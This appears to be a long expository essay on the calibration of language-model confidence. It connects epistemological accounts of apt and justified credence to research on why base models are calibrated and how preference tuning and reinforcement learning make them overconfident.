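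Two other doctors, Jim and Betsy, see a middle-aged man who has come into the emergency room with chest pain. Their evidence doesn't yet favour any particular cause. Betsy spreads her credence fairly evenly, but Jim has a hunch that the man is hyperventilating and gives that much more credence than the other possibilities. Konek stipulates that Jim isn't picking up on some subtle sign, since that would be further evidence. After seeing the same test results, both doctors are confident that the man is hyperventilating, and he is. Jim's credence is a little closer to the truth, but because of his hunch, its accuracy owes more to luck than Betsy's does.

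To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the only possible causes are hyperventilation and a heart attack, and a test points to the true one 80% of the time. Betsy starts with a credence of 0.5 in hyperventilation and Jim with 0.9. If the test points to hyperventilation, Betsy's credence rises to 0.8 and Jim's to 0.97. If it points to a heart attack, hers falls to 0.2 and his to 0.69. The table gives each one's expected squared error after the test, given the chances of a correct and an incorrect result.

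| Doctor | If the cause is hyperventilation | If the cause is a heart attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Betsy | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Jim | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Betsy's expected error is the same either way, so how well she does depends on the test, while Jim's expected error depends mostly on whether his hunch was right.

A strong starting opinion can be justified. If Jim had read that 90% of such patients are hyperventilating, his credence of 0.9 would have been a response to evidence. Konek allows for this by saying that skill reduces the influence of the starting credence only as far as the earlier evidence permits. He also thinks that skilled thinkers should give hypotheses equal consideration, meaning an equal chance of being discovered if true, but need not always start with equal credences.

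### The blind descent and the bribed voters

Konek supports the condition by claiming that a past fact helps to explain a success only if it helps to explain why the chance of success was what it was. This is because a past fact can influence a later event only through what happens in between, and those intervening events, together with the laws of nature, determine the later event's chance. Suppose someone's asthma clears up after they take a new drug, and they later learn that it was no more effective than a placebo in better trials. They would reasonably conclude that the drug hadn't affected their chance of recovery, and so hadn't explained the recovery.

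A Mars rover's landing illustrates the comparison with practical skill. The rover descends blind at first because a heat shield covers its sensors. After ejecting the shield and slowing down with a parachute, it takes readings and steers towards the landing site. If its guidance program is good, it is about as likely to land near the site whether it ends the blind phase directly overhead or half a mile to the north, so its position at that moment doesn't explain where it lands. A rover that blindly fired its rockets northwards might land closer if it happened to be south of the site, but then its position would explain its success. A skilled rover can still miss. Konek notes that Curiosity, which was extremely good at landing, came down a mile and a half from its target.

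One way to look for luck is to change something that isn't evidence, such as whether a hunch is right, and see whether the expected accuracy changes. If it doesn't, the hunch probably doesn't explain the accuracy. Konek warns that this test can mislead. Suppose a microbiologist grows cells in a good medium, but if she had chosen a worse medium, a colleague would have added a supplement to it. Her results would have been the same with either medium, but the good medium still helps to explain them.

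The check also can't establish skill by itself. Someone who gives every claim a credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 regardless of their hunches, but also regardless of their evidence. Skill requires credences to depend on the evidence and as little as possible on anything else.

Konek also uses an example to show that a credence can be what epistemologists call safe, meaning that it couldn't easily have been wrong, without being apt. An election forecaster has no idea how to read polls, but a benefactor who wants to build up the forecaster's confidence tracks her predictions and pays voters to make them come true. Her credences are accurate and couldn't easily have been otherwise, but none of this is due to her skill.

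A forecast can also be skillful without being safe. Suppose another forecaster reads the polls expertly and predicts a win for candidate A. Saboteurs try to drug the coffee of A's supporters on election morning, but they slip on the ice and break their vials. The forecaster is right because of her skill, though she could easily have been badly wrong. Konek still treats safety as a separate requirement for knowledge, but Sosa gave up that requirement in 2007. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he did so because people often know what they see even though they could easily be dreaming. On his view, a credence could be apt even if it might easily have been wrong.

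### What number the evidence calls for

Konek's condition specifies what should explain a credence's accuracy, but it is less direct about which number a given body of evidence warrants. Reliabilist accounts of justified credence address that question, and they differ mainly on what makes a credence justified.

Dunn starts from the calibration of the process that produced the credence. To rule out accidental calibration, he counts the credences the process would produce in nearby possible situations as well as those it actually produces. Suppose a professor lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane has always happened to be even-numbered, so everything she has learned from him is true. But she could easily have arrived at another time and been lied to, so her way of forming beliefs isn't reliable.

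Dunn accepts that a process can be perfectly reliable but not very informative. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients with swollen fingers have broken ones. One process considers only swelling and assigns a credence of 0.7 that each patient's finger is broken. Another also considers pain. It assigns 0.9 to the 50 patients in a lot of pain, 45 of whom have a broken finger, and 0.5 to the other 50, 25 of whom do. If these proportions are stable, both processes are perfectly calibrated, and Dunn counts them as equally reliable. The second has better resolution, which he suggests is a separate virtue. He concedes that a doctor who could use both would be more justified in relying on the second.

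Tang includes evidence in the definition of justified credence. A credence of x is justified if it rests on some ground, claims based on that ground are true about x of the time, and the person has no more inclusive ground for which the figure is different. Suppose someone seems to see an elephant and is confident that one is there, but ignores a memory of taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. The credence isn't justified, because the experience and the memory together support a much lower number. The condition about more inclusive grounds also counts against a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days and still says 20% after seeing strong signs of rain.

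Pettigrew argues that exactly the same credences satisfy both of these accounts once they are repaired. If we define Dunn's process as the one that produces a particular credence in a particular claim on a particular ground, its calibration depends on how often that claim is true when the person has that ground, which is the same frequency that Tang uses.

One repair concerns Tang's extra clause. Suppose one person learns that a fair die landed below 4 and, separately, that it landed above 1. A second person is told only that it landed on 2 or 3. Both give a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, just because the die is fair. Under Tang's clause, only the first person is at fault, since one of their grounds, that the number is below 4, makes the probability of an even number one third. Yet both people know that the number is 2 or 3, and how they learned it seems irrelevant. Pettigrew instead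 asks separately whether the credence fits the ground it actually rests on and whether it fits everything the person has to go on.

Pettigrew's main complaint is that neither Dunn nor Tang explains why anyone should want a justified credence. A credence could match many things, such as the share of people with the same evidence who believe the claim, and they don't explain why it should match the claim's probability given a person's ground. He answers that accuracy is what matters. If a claim has a probability of 0.7 given a certain ground, then under any strictly proper scoring rule a credence of 0.7 has the best expected accuracy for someone with that ground. For Dunn the credence is justified because the process is calibrated, for Tang because it fits its ground, and for Pettigrew because nothing else available has better expected accuracy.

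Pettigrew's explanation seems the best of the three for defining aptness. It keeps closeness to the truth as the aim of credence, as truth is the aim of belief, and uses the match with the evidence to judge whether the credence was formed skilfully. In Sosa's terms, a credence is accurate to the extent that it is close to the truth, adroit if it comes from a competence to match credence to evidence, and apt if that competence explains its accuracy. We should expect adroit credences to be calibrated over many cases, but calibration is not a further requirement for aptness, and other things can produce it.

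A well-judged confidence of 0.7 in a false claim is therefore adroit but not apt, like a good shot that the wind blows off target. If a model is calibrated at 70%, about 30% of the answers it gives with that confidence will be false, so its confidence in them can be adroit at best.

Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, objects that all three accounts allow fully justified credences to break the laws of probability. His own account measures a way of updating by its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations, and compares it with the best one available to the person. Suppose it rains in half of these situations, and looking out of the window gives the right answer 90% of the time. Someone who ignores the window and keeps a credence of 0.5 in rain has an average squared error of 0.25. Someone who moves to 0.9 when it looks rainy and 0.1 when it doesn't has an average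 squared error of 0.09. A way of updating that always gave 1 to the truth would be more accurate, but Beddor doesn't count it as available because it would have to give different credences on the same evidence, which violates a requirement he calls evidential constancy.

Comparing people with the best they can do would deal with Dunn's complaint about the cardinal process, but Tang had already considered this idea and found it too lenient. A person who can't follow a simple deduction may be doing the best they can, yet their credence in its conclusion still doesn't seem perfectly justified. Beddor is more willing to excuse such limits. A language model's confidence could likewise be judged against the best its evidence allows, or only against the best that particular model could manage.

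Beddor also offers an account of good starting assumptions, which Konek's condition needs. Under that condition, a hunch that succeeds is lucky because its success depends on what the world happens to be like. But the assumption that the future will resemble the past depends on the world in the same way, and no one can learn from evidence without some such assumption. For Beddor, good starting assumptions are the ones that tend to be accurate in situations like the person's own. If someone becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green each time they see a green one, they may be perfectly consistent, but they will be reliably wrong in a world like ours.

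### The test for a calibrated model

To apply this to a language model, we have to decide what its evidence is. Whether it really has credences is a separate question. The natural candidates are whatever it retained in usable form from its training text and the text in its prompt, including any documents a search tool has added. Both Tang and Pettigrew distinguish the ground of a credence, meaning what affected it, from the other evidence available. A passage in the prompt might therefore be part of a model's evidence without being the ground of its confidence.

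Evidence can mislead even a skilled model. If most of the text on a subject repeats the same mistake, and nothing in it reveals the mistake, high confidence in the mistake could be adroit. But a model would show a lack of skill if a thousand copies of one article raised its confidence as much as a thousand independent reports, because the extra copies add almost nothing to the evidence.

Other influences on a model's confidence are not evidence. These include an instruction to sound confident, the sampling temperature, and usually the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Training that rewards an assured tone would be another, if it raised the model's confidence without giving it information about the answers. Some cases are mixed. A user who writes "I think it's Sydney" has given some testimony, so a small shift in confidence could be reasonable, but a large one would need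 some reason to think the user knows.

A calibrated model passes the test if its confidence moves to about the level its evidence supports when that evidence changes, and stays nearly the same when only other things change. Its confidence must also be accurate because it responds in this way.

Grouping a model's answers by the evidence it had can reveal that its confidence ignored some of that evidence. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 70% confidence, and 140 are right. Each question came with a passage of text. In 100 cases the passage contained the answer, and the model got 95 of these right. In the other 100 the passage was irrelevant, and it got 45 right. The model is perfectly calibrated over the 200 answers, but it ignored whether the passage was relevant when setting its confidence, like the process that ignores pain in diagnosing broken fingers. A model that took this into account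 would have given about 95% in the first 100 cases and about 45% in the rest.

A researcher can also run the opposite check, keeping the evidence fixed while rewording the question, reordering the options or asking for a different tone, to see whether the model's confidence and its expected accuracy stay about the same. The effect that Kim and Kang found when they changed only the text before an answer would count against token probability on this check, unless the added text told the model something about how likely the answer was to be right. Small shifts needn't rule out apt confidence. Konek's condition comes in degrees, so a model's accuracy can be due partly to its evidence and partly to the wording of the prompt.

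A model could also resemble Jim. Suppose it is 90% confident by default about any history question, and it happens to get 90% of the history questions on a test right. If its training gave it good reason to expect this accuracy, the default is a response to evidence. If not, the default is a lucky hunch, and the model's accuracy should fall below 90% on questions about more obscure periods while its confidence stays the same.

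The example of the bribed voters also has a counterpart here. Someone who builds a test could keep replacing questions until the share of correct answers matched the model's confidence. The model would then be safely calibrated on every test that person built, without deserving any credit for it. Fitting a temperature to past results is a less extreme case, because the model still ranks the answers by confidence and the engineer only corrects the overall level. How much credit the model deserves in that case is a further question.

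The test is fairly easy to run with prompts, since a researcher can add a passage, remove it or swap it for one that supports a different answer. Varying what a model learned in training is harder. Researchers can compare facts that the training text covers often with ones it covers rarely, but rare facts may differ in other ways, such as being harder to state briefly. A cleaner method would be to train two small models on texts that differ only in how well they support certain claims, and see whether the difference in confidence matches the difference in accuracy.

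## How training on text produces calibration

The first stage of training penalizes a language model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. Nobody grades its answers or shows it how often it has been right, yet base models are often well calibrated. Calibration on multiple-choice tests isn't very surprising, because the penalty, log loss, is a proper scoring rule and the whole answer is a single letter. Calibration on open-ended questions is harder to explain, because the penalty applies to each token, while correctness depends on the meaning of the whole answer.

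### Early results

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by a team at the AI company Anthropic. The team tested four base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. On BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of tasks, and on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the largest model's probabilities were close to how often the answers were correct. This was true even of logic problems that the models found hard. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples.

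Calibration depended heavily on format. It was worse when a model had to write out its chosen option in full, and when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't fix this. With that option on the list, a model has to judge whether any of the others is right, rather than only weigh the options against each other.

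The team therefore showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was also well calibrated on this task, except that its probabilities were too extreme near 0% and 100%. The models then had the harder task of judging answers they had written themselves, to tasks such as trivia questions, arithmetic and short programs. Without solved examples, the probability they gave to "true" was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

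The solved examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. So the models could already do much of the sorting of right answers from wrong ones, and the examples helped them assign the right probabilities, much as relabelling helped forecaster C. The team also found that models of every size could judge a small model's answers more easily than a large one's. A model's own mistakes are presumably hard for it to spot because they are answers it rates as likely.

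### Predicting success from the question alone

In another experiment, the Anthropic team trained models to estimate the chance that they would answer a question correctly. A model first wrote 30 answers to each question, and the target was the fraction that were right. The table shows how well the largest model did on new questions after training on trivia alone, and after training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and guessing the last word of a passage. Neither kind of training included the school maths problems.

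| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model's ability to rank questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly partly carried over to new tasks, but its calibration often didn't. After training on trivia alone, it was very good at distinguishing the arithmetic problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On the last-word task, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by giving 50% every time.

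The estimates also responded to evidence. When the team asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% after they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, even though the model had been trained to make these estimates only on questions without articles. On maths problems, correct hints raised the estimates, hints meant for other problems lowered them, and wrong hints partly misled the models. This roughly fits Konek's account of skilled confidence, in which the evidence should explain as much of the accuracy as possible.

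A model could do all this by judging how hard a question is for anyone, without any information about itself. To check, the team compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different texts. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 41% and B's was 48%. Each model therefore had some information about its own abilities, but the difference of about six points is small.

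### From tokens to meanings

These experiments didn't explain why training on text should calibrate a model's answers to open questions. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation in November 2025.

It helps to start with the penalty for a whole answer, which is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. That total can be divided into a part for the meaning and a part for the wording:

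−ln p(answer) = −ln P(meaning) − ln p(wording | meaning)

Suppose 70% of a model's answers about the capital of France mean Paris, and a fifth of those read "It's Paris". The probability of "It's Paris" is then 14% and its penalty is 1.97, of which 0.36 is for the meaning and 1.61 for the wording. The 0.36 is the log loss of a 70% forecast that the answer is Paris. Training on tokens therefore includes a proper scoring rule for meanings. But training can improve the probability of a meaning only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, and whether it succeeds is the difficult part of the question.

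The theory works for any rule that groups the possible answers to a question. When the groups are meanings, Nakkiran and colleagues use sampled confidence. A second model shortens the answers and decides whether two agree, so that "Seattle, WA" counts as "Seattle". For most maths answers, a simple program extracts the final result. The model being tested counts as right if its most common answer is correct.

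### Why miscalibration wastes an easy saving

Suppose a model is 70% confident on a large set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It can lower its loss without learning any new facts. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it can scale down the probabilities of all wordings of its top answer so that they total 60%, and scale up those of all other answers to total 40%. Its loss then rises by 0.154 on the questions where the top answer is right and falls by 0.288 on the rest, an average reduction of 0.023 per question.

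The general case takes only a little more mathematics. Let r be the model's confidence and a the share of these questions on which it is right. If we multiply the probability of every answer in the favourite group by e^t and rescale so that everything adds up to 1, the average loss changes by

ln(1 − r + r e^t) − a t

The slope of this curve at t = 0 is r − a. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss. If the model is underconfident, the slope is negative, so a slightly positive t lowers the loss. When r equals a, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no other value of t lowers the loss.

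Nakkiran and colleagues prove the result for corrections that may use a different t at each level of confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if it has what they call local loss optimality, meaning that no such correction would lower its average loss on those questions. A model with this property can still be far from the best possible model, because other kinds of changes might lower its loss. They also prove a version for models that are only approximately calibrated.

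Forecaster A, who said 60% every time, would pass this test too, because it checks calibration and not resolution.

### The steps without a proof

To apply the theorem to real models, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a trained model has already learned any easily learned correction that would lower its loss. This is plausible, and much weaker than assuming the model is perfect. They cite a supporting theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and others. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then once the loss has been minimized over somewhat larger networks, none of those corrections can reduce it further. But no proof covers the models people actually train.

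The assumption must also hold for the questions on a test. A model that was overconfident about trivia and underconfident about maths could look well calibrated over its training text as a whole. To correct both errors, it would have to distinguish trivia from maths, which is easy. Errors could persist on groups of questions that are harder to recognize, which may be why good overall calibration can hide gaps like those Fedorova and colleagues found within a topic.

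It is less clear which corrections are easy for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts its answer with "Paris" or "It", each with a probability of 50%. Every answer that starts with "Paris" means Paris, and so do 40% of those that start with "It", so the total probability of answering Paris is 70%. To bring this down to 60% in the way described above, the model has to lower the probability of starting with "Paris" from 50% to 43%, and the probability of going on to Paris after "It" from 40% to 30%.

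So at every point, the model needs to estimate the chance that it will end up giving its most probable answer. If g is that chance after a given token, the correction multiplies the token's probability by 1 − g + g e^t, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, the correction takes only a small amount of extra computation. A correction that is easy to compute might still be hard to learn, and they leave that question open.

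A base model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to answer. It doesn't have to identify the correct answer. If about 70% of its answers to a question about the capital of France would mean Paris, it only has to predict that percentage from the question. Researchers can test this condition without an answer key, using only the questions and the model's own answers.

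### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions:

- GSM8K, which has school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, most of which is at the level of mathematics competitions
- TriviaQA
- SimpleQA, whose makers picked questions that OpenAI's models found hard

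They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 answers to every question at a temperature of 1. Each prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths, after reasoning step by step.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. This strongly supports the theory, because the models came from several developers and the sets differ widely in subject and difficulty. Many of the tuned models were overconfident, but this doesn't contradict the theory, which covers only training with log loss.

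Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between calibration and size. Even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Developers often don't publish the details of training, so the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found that it didn't correlate with calibration error. This differs from the multiple-choice results, where larger models were better calibrated. A small model that gives many different answers to a hard question has low confidence and is usually wrong, so its confidence can still match its accuracy.

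They also tested the condition about self-prediction more directly. They added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be trained while the original ones stay fixed, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained each adapter to read a GSM8K problem and immediately produce final answers in the same proportions as the model's own 50 answers, even when the model normally reasoned first. With three styles of answer, this gave 15 combinations of model and style. The model was well calibrated in the combinations where the adapter could match its answers closely, and poorly calibrated in the rest.

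This is what the theory predicts, but the test was small, covering one family of models and one set of problems. Self-prediction was poor whenever models reasoned step by step, and otherwise only when the smallest model answered in sentences. Reasoning changes many things at once, so it could harm both calibration and self-prediction without one causing the other. The smallest model is more informative because it did poorly on both without any reasoning, but it is only one case. A stronger test would vary how well models can predict their own answers while keeping the style of answer the same.

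### When the model reasons first

Base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on both sets of maths problems and tended to be underconfident. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem give 42, and the other 20 give many different numbers. The model's confidence in 42 is 60%. But arithmetic mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer, so the most common answer on problems like this is almost always right.

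To remove the underconfidence, training would have to teach the model to favour, from its first words, the lines of reasoning that end at 42, but the model usually can't tell where its reasoning will end until it has done most of it. Reasoning is useful because it lets a model reach answers it couldn't have given at once, which is also why the self-prediction condition fails. The same base models were well calibrated when they had to answer the maths problems immediately.

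The underconfidence also depends on treating the 50 solutions as a vote, because 60% is too low only for the answer that wins. A single solution picked at random would be right 60% of the time, so 60% would be the right confidence in that solution.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, appear to have found the opposite. They sampled ten long, reasoned answers to each question on seven sets of science and maths problems, and found that agreement among the answers was well calibrated. Part of the difference probably comes from how they measured calibration. On multiple-choice questions, they checked separately for each option whether the ten answers judged it correct, and answers can vary much less on a yes-or-no question. One of their main measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, would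 be perfect even if the accuracy in every group were halfway between the confidence and 100%.

Müller and colleagues also left base models out of this experiment, because those models couldn't do the task well enough, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. But it suggests that agreement can be calibrated in tuned models that reason at length, where the theory gives no reason to expect it. If so, something else must also produce calibration.

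### Other measures and longer texts

The explanation covers sampled confidence, and a model calibrated by that measure may be poorly calibrated by another. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models on MMLU. The calibration error of the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters was between 0.04 and 0.10. When the same models were shown each option in turn and asked for their confidence in it as a percentage, the error was between 0.17 and 0.52. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that gave every option a high percentage would have a large calibration error.

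Log loss trains a model to write the percentage that would probably come next in a text. But when a person writes "I'm 90% sure", the number describes that person's confidence, so the model could predict it well without learning anything about its own confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues think a model's stated confidence might also become calibrated under some kinds of training, but they didn't study this.

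The evidence from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer is mixed. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged these probabilities and found that base models were better calibrated than their tuned versions on TriviaQA. They then had base models score answers that the tuned versions had written. On TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error of three tuned models from 0.17–0.34 to 0.03–0.11. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the base models' scores still had errors of 0.23–0.32. However, this test does not quite match the case the theory describes, because the base models were scoring another model's answers.

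In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's average penalty on human text with its entropy, which is its average penalty on text it writes itself. They call a model calibrated if the two are equal, which doesn't directly measure whether its answers are correct. In base models of up to about 70 billion parameters, the two were close at the start of a text, but the entropy rose as the text got longer. When a model happens to write an odd word, it has to continue from that word, and it saw few such continuations in training.

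Larger models were hardly any better at this when writing encyclopedia articles or stories, though they did improve on computer code. Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which a text goes wrong once it includes a word that appeared only once in training. Because ordinary prose has so many rare words, halving the error would take roughly a thousand times as much training data for stories, compared with about eight times as much for code.

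They also prove that a correction can make the two numbers nearly equal without raising the loss on human text. The correction requires a good prediction of how much entropy will follow each possible next token. So here too, a model that controls only its next token can correct the text as a whole only with a prediction of where the rest is likely to go.

### What a calibrated base model can predict about itself

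If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, a calibrated base model that has just read a question already has an easily usable estimate of how its own answers would be spread over different meanings. The randomized forecaster in Foster and Vohra's theorem needs less information than this, since it simply keeps correcting its past errors. But the estimate is a prediction of what the model will write, so a model could predict perfectly that 70% of its answers would be "Sydney" without having any sign that they were wrong.

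The theory also doesn't specify where in the network this information is or how the model uses it. A successful adapter shows that a little extra training can turn the model's internal states into a prediction of its answers, but not that the model was already making that prediction or that the prediction influenced its choice of tokens. To find out, researchers could look for an internal signal that tracks the spread of answers, change it, and see whether the probabilities of the first few tokens change as the correction requires.

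Nakkiran and colleagues expect a model trained on log loss to match its training text in every respect that is easy for it to learn, not just in confidence levels. In the earlier example, a model was 70% confident whether or not the passage in its prompt was relevant. Changing its confidence to match its accuracy, 95% with a relevant passage and 45% with an irrelevant one, would reduce its log loss by an average of 0.17 per question, about seven times as much as correcting 70% to 60% in the example above. If questions with passages are common in the training text, and a model can easily tell which passages are relevant, training strongly favors adjusting its confidence accordingly. The same training that produces calibration can therefore also produce resolution and make a model's confidence depend on its evidence.

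The calibration described so far is to the text, and it carries over to the truth only where the text is reliable. If 70% of the writing that answers a question repeats a popular mistake, log loss rewards a model for giving that mistake a probability of 70%. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The Anthropic team had found large models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but in a multiple-choice format where the correct answer was always among the options. The Anthropic team also says that its analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say.

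## How preference tuning and reinforcement learning erode calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two graphs of GPT-4's calibration on part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, one for the base model and one for the model after tuning. For each question, OpenAI took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, sorted them into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but according to the caption, the later training "hurts calibration significantly".

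Tuning didn't make GPT-4 worse at answering questions. OpenAI found that the tuned and untuned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, and that tuning greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA. But developers usually tune a model in several stages, and OpenAI's graphs don't show which stage worsened GPT-4's calibration.

### Which stage does the damage

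Before preference tuning, developers usually train the base model on examples of good answers to instructions. This supervised tuning still uses log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by preference tuning. Only the version with preference tuning was significantly miscalibrated, as measured by sampled confidence.

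The preference tuning in this case was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate preference model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Unlike log loss, the DPO objective doesn't reward a model for matching its probabilities to frequencies, so the result fits the theory of why base models are calibrated. The comparison is fairly well controlled because each version started from the one before, but it covers only one family of models.

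*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found instead that supervised instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly, especially with poorly distributed synthetic examples, and that three rounds of RLHF afterwards did little further harm. The two results are compatible because log loss calibrates a model to the text it is trained on, and a narrow set of artificial examples may represent the test questions poorly. Training for too long can also damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues note that image classifiers can become badly overconfident because developers keep training them after their log loss on new examples has started to rise. The same could happen to a language model trained several times on a small set of instructions.

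*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that a further round of RLHF worsened calibration in two small tuned models. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for both models on both sets of arithmetic problems tested, by between 0.02 and 0.08.

Some of the miscalibration after RLHF was underconfidence. One model got 97.8% of the easier problems right but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, which was 0.022. The rest must have been underconfidence.

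### How a reward changes the probabilities

Preference tuning typically tries to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to where it started. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability for an answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The usual measure of drift is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over the tuned model's answers, and a number β sets the size of the penalty for it. Training then tries to maximize

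Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/p(y))]

To find the best π, define a new distribution

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then r(y) equals β ln(q(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z, and substituting this turns the quantity to be maximized into

β ln Z − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/q(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and q are equal. So the best tuned model multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results.

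Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. If the likelier answer gets one more point of reward and β is 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds in its favour by e², or about 7.4. The model's confidence rises to 94.5%, but on questions like this the answer is still right 70% of the time. On the preference model's scale, a one-point lead means people would choose that answer about 73% of the time, so a moderate preference can produce near certainty. If people preferred the less likely answer by the same margin, the model would become 76% confident in an answer that is right 30% of the time.

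The formula has the same form as Bayes's rule. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 would be correct if a one-point lead were 7.4 times as likely when the answer is true as when it is false. But people may prefer an answer because it is clear, polite or assured, which is much weaker evidence that it is true. Developers also don't normally choose β to match the strength of the evidence. In terms of Konek's condition, the tuned model's confidence then depends partly on something other than its evidence.

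Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence even when the reward tracks the truth, as when an automatic check gives 1 point to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. This happens when a model can't tell which questions it is getting wrong. Suppose each question has one answer with a 70% chance of being right and another with a 30% chance, and the model gives each answer at that rate. It is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of its attempts. Always giving the likelier answer would raise this to 70%, so training pushes the probability of that answer towards 100% unless there is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Accuracy rises by 12 points, but a model that was perfectly calibrated becomes overconfident by 30 points, because it puts almost all its probability on answers that are right 70% of the time.

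In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) similarly argue that reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to any choice with even a slight advantage, until the model is nearly certain of it. They argue that DPO has a similar effect because its loss depends only on how far the preferred answer has gained on the other, not on how probable either is. If a pair of answers appears only once in the training data, the model can always lower its loss by widening the gap between them.

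### Training on checkable answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on maths problems whose answers could be checked automatically. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more probable, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%.

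The models were already very overconfident before this training. On two sets of competition problems, every model that Ma and colleagues tested had an ECE above 0.3. They call these "base models", but Qwen3-8B is a base model only in the sense that their own training started from it. Xie and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 models had already been through GRPO as the last step of their training, so Qwen3-8B's overconfidence doesn't contradict the finding that base models are well calibrated.

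The studies also measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often a model's answers agreed, while Ma and colleagues used stated confidence and the token probabilities of whole solutions. Ma and colleagues define a solution's probability as the product of its token probabilities, but their figures are probably averages over the tokens, because a 1,000-token solution would have a product of 0.88 only if its tokens had probabilities of about 99.99% on average. Such an average mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, so it can be high for a wrong solution if the steps after an early mistake follow predictably. Kim and Kang's average over tokens also made models look overconfident when it included the prompt that had produced the answers. These results therefore don't show that base models are overconfident when researchers measure confidence by how often sampled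 answers agree.

The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems. The overconfidence column is meant to count only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Measure | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
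| Stated confidence | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

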